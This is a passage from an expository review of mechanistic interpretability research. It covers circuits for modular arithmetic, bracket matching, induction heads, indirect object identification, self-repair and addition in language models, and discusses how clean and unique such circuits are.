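Much of the variety in modular addition therefore seems to depend on the level of description. There may be only one general procedure, but there are still many circuits of nodes and edges, because networks differ in which frequencies they use, how many they use, and how reliable each copy is. The general procedure also doesn't specify how many neurons each frequency needs, and McCracken and colleagues could not explain why networks without a trained embedding or a second hidden layer use every available frequency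 instead of a handful.

### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

Modular multiplication is a clearer case of a circuit that looked messy because of how it was described. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, a 2024 study of modular polynomials, reported that networks trained to multiply used all frequencies equally, while those trained to add used only a few. Multiplication therefore seemed to have no simple formula.

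*The Discrete-Log Clock* traces this result to the order in which the researchers listed the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. The numbers begin 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40, 7, 21 when listed by exponent. Multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 17 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, or 21. A network can therefore multiply by running the Clock on exponents, which wrap around at 112. Its waves are smooth along the list of powers, but they look like noise when the numbers are listed in their usual order.

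The study trained a transformer with the same design and settings as the original addition network, then analyzed the same weights and activations with the numbers in two orders. In the usual order, no frequency stood out in the embedding and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. When the numbers were sorted by exponent, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons were each tuned to one. The same structure appeared with ten different primes, but in only about 80 percent of training runs for the prime 113. The evidence is also less complete than it is for addition, because it consists only of patterns in the weights and activations, with no test of removing the four frequencies.

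An analyst who didn't know about discrete logarithms could easily have mistaken this circuit for an untidy one. Counting frequencies or neurons to judge tidiness therefore partly measures how well the chosen coordinates suit the task, and for most tasks nobody knows the right coordinates beforehand.

### Matching brackets without a stack

Knowing a task well can also mislead researchers, because a network need not use the algorithm people would choose. A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]". The textbook method is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. A transformer could imitate this with an attention head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had seen such heads.

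In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on brackets of two types, nested up to four deep. All predicted the closing bracket with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most had no stack-like attention pattern. The patterns also varied greatly with the random starting weights. Across 40 starting points, the average difference between two networks' patterns on one test sequence was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

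A mathematical analysis by Wen and colleagues explains why so many attention patterns work. A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come next, so the two brackets' contributions to the second layer's output should cancel. For a two-layer transformer whose first layer records only each bracket's type and depth, they proved that perfect prediction at every length requires this cancellation, and that the cancellation is sufficient if the MLP is suitable. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives every earlier token the same weight. That uniform pattern contains no information about the nesting, but networks with attention fixed in this way reached more than 99 percent accuracy.

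These networks could still be following an algorithm that can be described. The balance condition is part of one, but it involves several components together and can't be seen in the attention pattern alone. Many of the trained networks had not fully learned this condition. They had trained on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, and their accuracy dropped on sequences of 400 to 500. A training penalty that encouraged balance improved their performance on long sequences. In this case the untidiness partly reflected an imperfect solution, as it did in the permutation networks with higher loss.

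### Counting every explanation

These researchers all stopped once they had found a good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could search for every explanation that fit. They asked whether only one explanation meets the usual standards for a circuit, a property they call identifiability, after a similar idea in statistics.

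Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subset of its nodes and edges as a separate network, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

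Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose activations could represent the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

These totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. A circuit only had to give the right output and didn't have to be minimal, so two circuits could differ by a single unnecessary edge. XOR also has only four input combinations, even with the small random variations that Méloux and colleagues added, so there is little behaviour to test an explanation against. But they report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation would still have left more than one. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the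 median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Networks trained to compute more logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but there was no clear change beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

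Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict or control the network. This is reasonable for some purposes, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim to have found the algorithm the network uses. Another is to set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and requiring a justification for any parts left out. A third is to ask for several kinds of evidence instead of a high score on one test. They also allow that uniqueness may be unattainable. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

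Finally, the problem might occur only in toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think anyone who relies on it should show why the problem would disappear in larger models. Early results are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, while *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found fewer alternative circuits when a model was confident of its answer.

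## How clean are the circuits found in ordinary language models?

In ordinary language models, researchers can often find a small group of parts that does most of a task, and can say roughly what each part does. But they haven't explained any of these circuits as fully as the Clock. Their descriptions tend to fail on unusual inputs, and when they remove a part, later parts often make up for the loss.

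### Induction heads

The cleanest example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" later appears again. An induction head then raises the logit of "ley". This takes two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the next position, so the residual stream at "ley" contains the information that the previous token was "Durs". The second, the induction head, uses that information at the repeated "Durs" to attend to "ley" and copy it. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so the model need not have seen the name in training.

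Researchers at the AI company Anthropic discovered induction heads in toy transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. As expected, one-layer transformers had none, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied 34 transformers of different sizes during training. The weights of the larger ones were too hard to read, so the researchers identified induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence that occurs twice. To qualify, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token the first time, and raise that token's logit.

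Induction heads appeared early in training in models of every size with at least two layers. At the same time, the models suddenly became better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. They suggested that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, partly through a looser version that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. Ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

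Later researchers have partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. Without induction heads, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Function-vector heads, which add a representation of the task itself to the residual stream, may also contribute to in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that the two mechanisms are separate, although correlated, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

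The mechanism of an induction head still looks clean. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the weights behind an induction head in a small transformer have a simple structure, and that only three dimensions of the space of possible weights account for its emergence. But in a language model, an induction head is a general-purpose part that can belong to several circuits. GPT-2 small, for example, uses induction heads for a different job when it identifies indirect objects.

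### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues published this circuit in 2022 and believed their work was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit identifies the name that occurs twice and outputs the other name, Mary. On sentences like this, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time.

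Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced only what the head sends directly to the logits, using its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference changed a lot, the head belonged in the circuit. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input. This method, called path patching, led them to a computation with three stages:

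1. **Detecting the repetition.** At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Four induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", which they find with the help of two previous-token heads. Both groups pass on the position of the first "John".
2. **Ruling out the repeated name.** At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". They add information to the residual stream that makes the next heads attend less to "John".
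3. **Copying the remaining name.** Also at "to", three name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The evidence for the second stage is particularly good. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues reversed each one by patching in activations from altered sentences. Reversing the identity lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position lowered it to −0.99. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had the right one.

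The circuit also suggests that repeating both names can cause the model to make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 percent of the time, compared with only 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence was about John. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

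The three stages account for 16 of the circuit's 26 heads. Two of the others are negative name mover heads, which attend to names as the name movers do but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. The remaining eight are backup name mover heads, which take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers. Only four of these closely resemble name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The count of eight is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on a cut-off that Wang and colleagues chose.

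These extra heads make the circuit more complete but less faithful. The full circuit's logit difference falls 0.46 short of the model's, while a 13-head version without negative or backup heads comes within about 0.1. But the smaller circuit behaves less like the model when researchers remove further parts from both.

The circuit's size is also hard to state fairly. Its 26 heads are 18 percent of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues give 1.1 percent because they count every head separately at every token position. Neither figure includes the 12 MLP blocks, which they left running in all their experiments. GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first, and nobody knew what those blocks contributed.

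Later findings have complicated this account. *Beyond Components* (2025) divides heads into directions and finds that one name mover combines several functions, including distinguishing people from actions. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, other researchers have traced circuits for individual prompts and found that these circuits fall into families. Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the task that share few edges, and they argue that backup heads can't explain the small overlap. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still treats the 26 heads as the correct answer when it compares methods for finding circuits.

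### Testing published circuits

A circuit can have a good average score and still fail badly on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such inputs by testing the indirect object circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also from GPT-2 small, completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer toy transformer without MLP blocks and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

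For each task, they paired each of 1,000 test inputs with each of 1,000 inputs that supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. This divergence is 0 when the two agree exactly and grows as they differ more.

The indirect object circuit did worst, with an average divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. Many of its worst failures involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The docstring circuit had a maximum of 12.07, and it sometimes predicted the parameter name "file", which appeared only in the input that supplied the replacements. The greater-than circuit did best, with a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases,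 its most likely answer matched the model's.

This test is harder than the original one. Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names, and their replacement activations were averages over sentences with the same template. In the later test, the replacement sentence could also have a different object and place, and the divergence covered every possible next token. A circuit could therefore give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one and still score badly. Even so, the romantic examples use ordinary sentences from the original task, and the test included only eight possible objects, so other objects might cause further failures.

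Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests to check circuits against three ideals:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the model is to outscore the circuit.
- **Independence.** When the circuit is missing, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
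- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these tests to the three circuits above, an induction circuit from a toy transformer, and two synthetic circuits. The synthetic ones came from Tracr, a tool that converts a human-written program into transformer weights, so their correct circuits were known in advance.

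| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (toy model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Of the circuits produced by training, only those from toy models passed any of the tests. Both circuits from GPT-2 small contained unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This helps explain why the greater-than circuit did well on difficult inputs but failed the minimality test.

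Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one. A circuit that fails a test can still have some value. Both circuits from GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's edges.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

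In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a much larger model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. When required to give the letter, Chinchilla got 68 percent right, while a seven-billion-parameter version got 26 percent, about the same as guessing. They examined only how Chinchilla turns the correct answer into a letter, not how it determines which answer is correct.

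The researchers ranked heads and MLP blocks by direct effect, which is how much a part's own output adds to the logit of the right letter. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks, but 32 heads and 13 blocks accounted for 80 percent of the total positive direct effect. The researchers then patched the activations of all 45 parts from one question into another. This restored most of the model's performance on the first question, so the methods had scaled well enough to locate the last stage of the circuit, though the earlier stages were known only in outline.

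The most important heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Each head chooses a letter by comparing a query, computed at the end of the prompt, with a key at each letter. These vectors have 128 dimensions, but the researchers could compress them to three without reducing the heads' performance. In one head, the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the correct letter's key.

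Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second option". If so, the compressed version should still work with different labels. It worked when they removed the introduction to the question or changed the punctuation between the options. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, it recovered only a third to a half of the performance, as measured by the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The description was only partly right, because the heads also depend on the particular letters.

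Other parts were harder to describe. Some heads attend to all four letters about equally, others mostly to one fixed letter, and the boundaries between the types are vague. Most of the 13 MLP blocks strongly support just one or two of the letters. The two parts with the largest direct effects had surprisingly little influence when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually. The researchers had no satisfying explanation but suspected that later parts of the model were compensating for the change.

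### Self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of later parts of a model to make up for an ablated part. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an early example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in the seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that required the model to recall a fact, such as that Honus Wagner played baseball. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

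McGrath and colleagues observed two kinds of response to ablation. In one, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, as when layer 20 compensated for layer 18. In the other, which they call a reduction in erasure, later MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer lowered it less. This second response can occur without a backup component. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both the 1.0 and the subtraction it triggered, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

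In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model's developers had not used dropout, so self-repair does not require it, contrary to the guess by Wang and colleagues. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the investigation to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model did better without the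 head.

Some of this self-repair comes from layer normalisation, not from a response by other heads or neurons. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits are scaled up. In an invented example, one head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if the smaller divisor raises everything by 2 percent, the logit becomes 9.69, and the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5.

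Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. The figure is rough because the ratios they averaged were so extreme on some tokens that they had to be limited to between 0 and 100 percent. The method of ablation also matters. For one head in a 160-million-parameter model, zero ablation increased the remaining logits on all the tokens they examined, while resample ablation did so on 91 percent.

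Much of the remaining self-repair comes from a few neurons erasing less, but which neurons do this varies with the text. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head, no neuron in the last MLP block was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens. It would therefore be hard to add a fixed set of repairing neurons to a circuit.

They also reconsidered the backup heads in GPT-2 small. On more varied text, these heads sometimes copy names even without ablation. They also start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that several heads can copy the name, and that the earlier ones usually do so first and signal that it has been done. The heads look like backups partly because researchers studied them on such a narrow task. This explanation doesn't seem to apply to every kind of head, however. Rushing and Nanda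 report informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, which may be one reason the induction circuit looks so clean.

Self-repair makes a part's importance hard to define as well as to measure. A head can have a large direct effect even though ablating it changes almost nothing. One could call it important because it normally supplies the answer, or unimportant because the model works almost as well without it. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each part belongs in it. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair. Borderline parts and backups are more likely to be misjudged.

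*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that researchers can easily miss backup heads if they ablate heads one at a time. When the study ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 percent of the time, little better than chance. When it ranked the heads by their behaviour after the three name movers were removed, the figure was 94 percent.

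Other recent work questions whether backups really switch on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single ablation can't distinguish a part that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Telling them apart would require removing the original part gradually. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a related experiment in which ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt were removed, one after another, from a 410-million-parameter model. As more heads were removed, the backups contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so.

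Many models may also compensate in this way during normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, even when nothing is ablated. The pattern develops during training. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it, so ablating a layer in these models also changes the next layer's correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so its circuits may lack a complication that is common in newer models.

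## Why is addition tidier in a toy model than in a language model?

Addition offers the closest comparison between toy models and language models because researchers have reverse-engineered it in both, but the two kinds of model learn different tasks. The network that learned the Clock only adds modulo 113 and has 12,769 possible inputs. Language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else the text contains. Skill at one task doesn't imply skill at the other. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers well but fails at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

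The three main accounts of addition in language models describe it as a collection of small rules, as movement along a helix, and as two parallel calculations. Much of the apparent conflict between these accounts arises because they describe the model at different levels.

### A collection of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from problems with other answers, such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model compute the answer.

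This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit gets 96 percent of problems right. In the later MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough for high faithfulness.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which Nikankin and colleagues call heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as whether the first number is even. The problem 226 − 68 satisfies many rules, and each adds a little to the logit of 158. Together they raise it above the logits of the other numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each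 operator to at least one type of rule.

Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems where their rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got most of the affected problems right, partly because other rules applied to them too. Nikankin and colleagues also ablated neurons from several of the rules that applied to a particular problem, which lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

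They concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers. The rules are also imperfect. On average, problems that the smaller Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons for the problems it got wrong contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how language models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent.

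In all three models, nine quantities approximate the representation of a number *a*: *a* itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix that makes one full turn each time *a* increases by T. The models combine four circles, one for each period, with one shared line.

Waves in a model's number representations are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 even in how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a simple classifier could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's representation.

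Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix approximation of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. An approximation using the nine directions that explain most of the variance in the activations raised it by 6.13, and one using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

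Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for *a* + *b*, and blocks 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. This resembles the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, though they say it may also use other methods. The original account of the Clock had a similar gap, which later researchers filled for simpler networks.

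The rest of the description is also less exact than in the toy model. About 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80 percent of the prompts. When fitted waves replaced these neurons' inputs, the model kept roughly 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through features in an approximate copy of the model. For 36 + 59, they found two paths:

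1. **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers. This activates another feature for a sum near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, much like an entry in a memorised addition table. This activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The first path doesn't have to be precise, because any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the usual school method, including the carried 1.

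The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so it should be 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature's role can be described, but Haiku uses it for citations and tables as well as arithmetic.

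Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in these cases, they explain only a small fraction of what the model is doing, so Haiku may use more than the two paths to add.

### An addition module in Llama

Feucht and colleagues help connect these accounts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle, where it might have been expected to move six places around.

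Patching supports this explanation. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" when patched into a question about months. In the other direction, activations from the question about August tended to make the model answer 14 to an addition problem, or sometimes 114. The model had often calculated the right sum even when it named the wrong month. For example, it gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, but patching showed that it had reached 30. Across such mistakes, the right sum appeared in 63 percent of the interventions.

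The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the block's neurons. Zero-ablating them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while ablating all the block's other neurons lowered it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on one circle. Questions about months, weekdays and hours use many of the same neurons.

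Llama's MLP neurons also differ from the ReLU neurons in the original toy model, which can't multiply their inputs. Each Llama neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that responds to the starting point and another that responds to the number of steps. These neurons might therefore do the multiplication directly, without the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found in a toy model. In ordinary addition, however, both factors respond to a mixture of the two numbers being added, so this explanation doesn't apply.

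Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete. To change the model's answer by moving its position on the circles, the researchers had to amplify the circles' contribution to about ten times its natural size. They also didn't explain how the model converts 14 to February, and they studied only one model.

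### Do the accounts conflict?

The three accounts partly describe the same kind of mechanism in different ways. The table shows the remainders that four circles would represent for 36 + 59. Its last column gives the angle between consecutive numbers on each circle.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Angle between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 36° |
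| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 3.6° |

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, as the second path in Haiku does. The circle with period 100 could identify the whole answer, but 94, 95 and 96 are so close together on it that a small error would confuse them, so in practice it gives something closer to a rough size. The circle with period 2 helps tell these numbers apart by placing 95 opposite 94 and 96. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the two neurons with period 2, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

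Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds only to odd sums a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would call it part of a circle. The Clock's neurons would also look like heuristics if researchers examined them one at a time, since each responds most strongly to sums at regular intervals. The important neurons in GPT-J, a model in both of the earlier studies, have inputs with the same periods as the helix. Haiku appears in neither study, so its resemblance to the other models is only suggestive.

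The neuron counts are harder to compare. Nikankin and colleagues counted 3,200 neurons across 16 layers, including those that turn the result into an answer, and their problems involved numbers up to 1,000. The 28 neurons cover one step in one layer for numbers up to 100, and Feucht and colleagues think their cut-off excluded some neurons with longer periods.

Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of a more complicated mechanism, and nobody has shown that circles explain all their heuristics. The helix also does worse than a general nine-dimensional approximation on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5.

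Addition in a language model looks less disorderly than a collection of unrelated rules, but the clearest difference from the toy model is that the explanation leaves more out. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of their network that the Clock explained, its loss improved slightly. In the language models, keeping only the explained parts made performance worse.

### Which training conditions matter?

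Training conditions might explain some of this difference. A toy model usually learns one task, sees the same examples many times, and trains long enough for weight decay to remove unneeded weights and for its answers to become almost perfect. Language-model training differs in all these ways at once, so comparing the two finished models can't show which differences matter.

**Number of tasks.** Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters only on addition. In one version, every number and sum was a single token, and the networks went through about 500,000 different addition problems roughly 1,000 times. This setup was much closer to a toy model's, but the number representations varied with the random starting weights and the optimiser, the method for updating the weights. Simple classifiers could not read a number's remainder modulo 2, 5 or 10 from these representations.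 With one optimiser, one of the two networks never learned to add unseen pairs.

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer of the same size on 10 billion tokens of web text, and it did much better. On a scale from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect, the classifiers scored 96 on even and odd numbers and 85 on last digits. Training on one task is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of order. But the classifiers tested representations, not circuits, and a network could run a tidy Clock at frequencies unrelated to 10.

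A second version of the addition experiment suggests that the task matters. It used numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. To produce each token of the answer, the network had to add two numbers, and sometimes a carry, modulo 1,000. The classifiers were almost perfect with both optimisers. The longer problems also repeated far less often, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modular addition. But Fu and colleagues also trained networks on six-digit addition in different bases. Base 10 produced orderly remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 produced them modulo 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the classifiers did no better than chance. The Clock may be tidy partly because its task is explicitly modular.

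Méloux and colleagues tested the effect of the number of tasks more directly in logic-gate networks. Adding gates at first reduced the number of possible explanations, the opposite of what we would expect if more tasks always made circuits messier. The evidence for language models is less direct. Goodfire argues that having a limited number of parameters makes a model more likely to reuse the same mechanism across tasks. If so, learning many tasks would make circuits less separate but might also prevent the model from learning several versions of addition.

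The Clock network was trained on each pair 40,000 times, which was enough for it to memorise the answers and later replace them with a general method. A language model is trained on most of its text only about once, although common sums may occur many times in that text. It may therefore have less memorised material to clean up later, but it also gets less training on any particular example.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar sequence in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. They found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced. The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually, and at each stage the part already present accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution. This shows that the two kinds of model developed differently, but not that the number of passes was responsible. Fu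 and colleagues' networks show that many passes don't guarantee an orderly result, but their study didn't vary the number of passes alone.

**Weight decay and time for cleanup.** This cause has the best experimental support, but only from grokking in toy models. Its role in language models has been argued for without direct experimental evidence. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay too, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

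Timing may matter more. Once the Clock network made almost no errors, shrinking its weights was the main way left to improve. A language model never reaches this point, because even a perfect model could not predict every next word of ordinary text. It can keep reducing its errors throughout training, so making a somewhat wasteful method of addition more efficient may never become the best way to improve. Nikankin and colleagues leave open whether stronger regularisation would reduce the models' reliance on heuristics.

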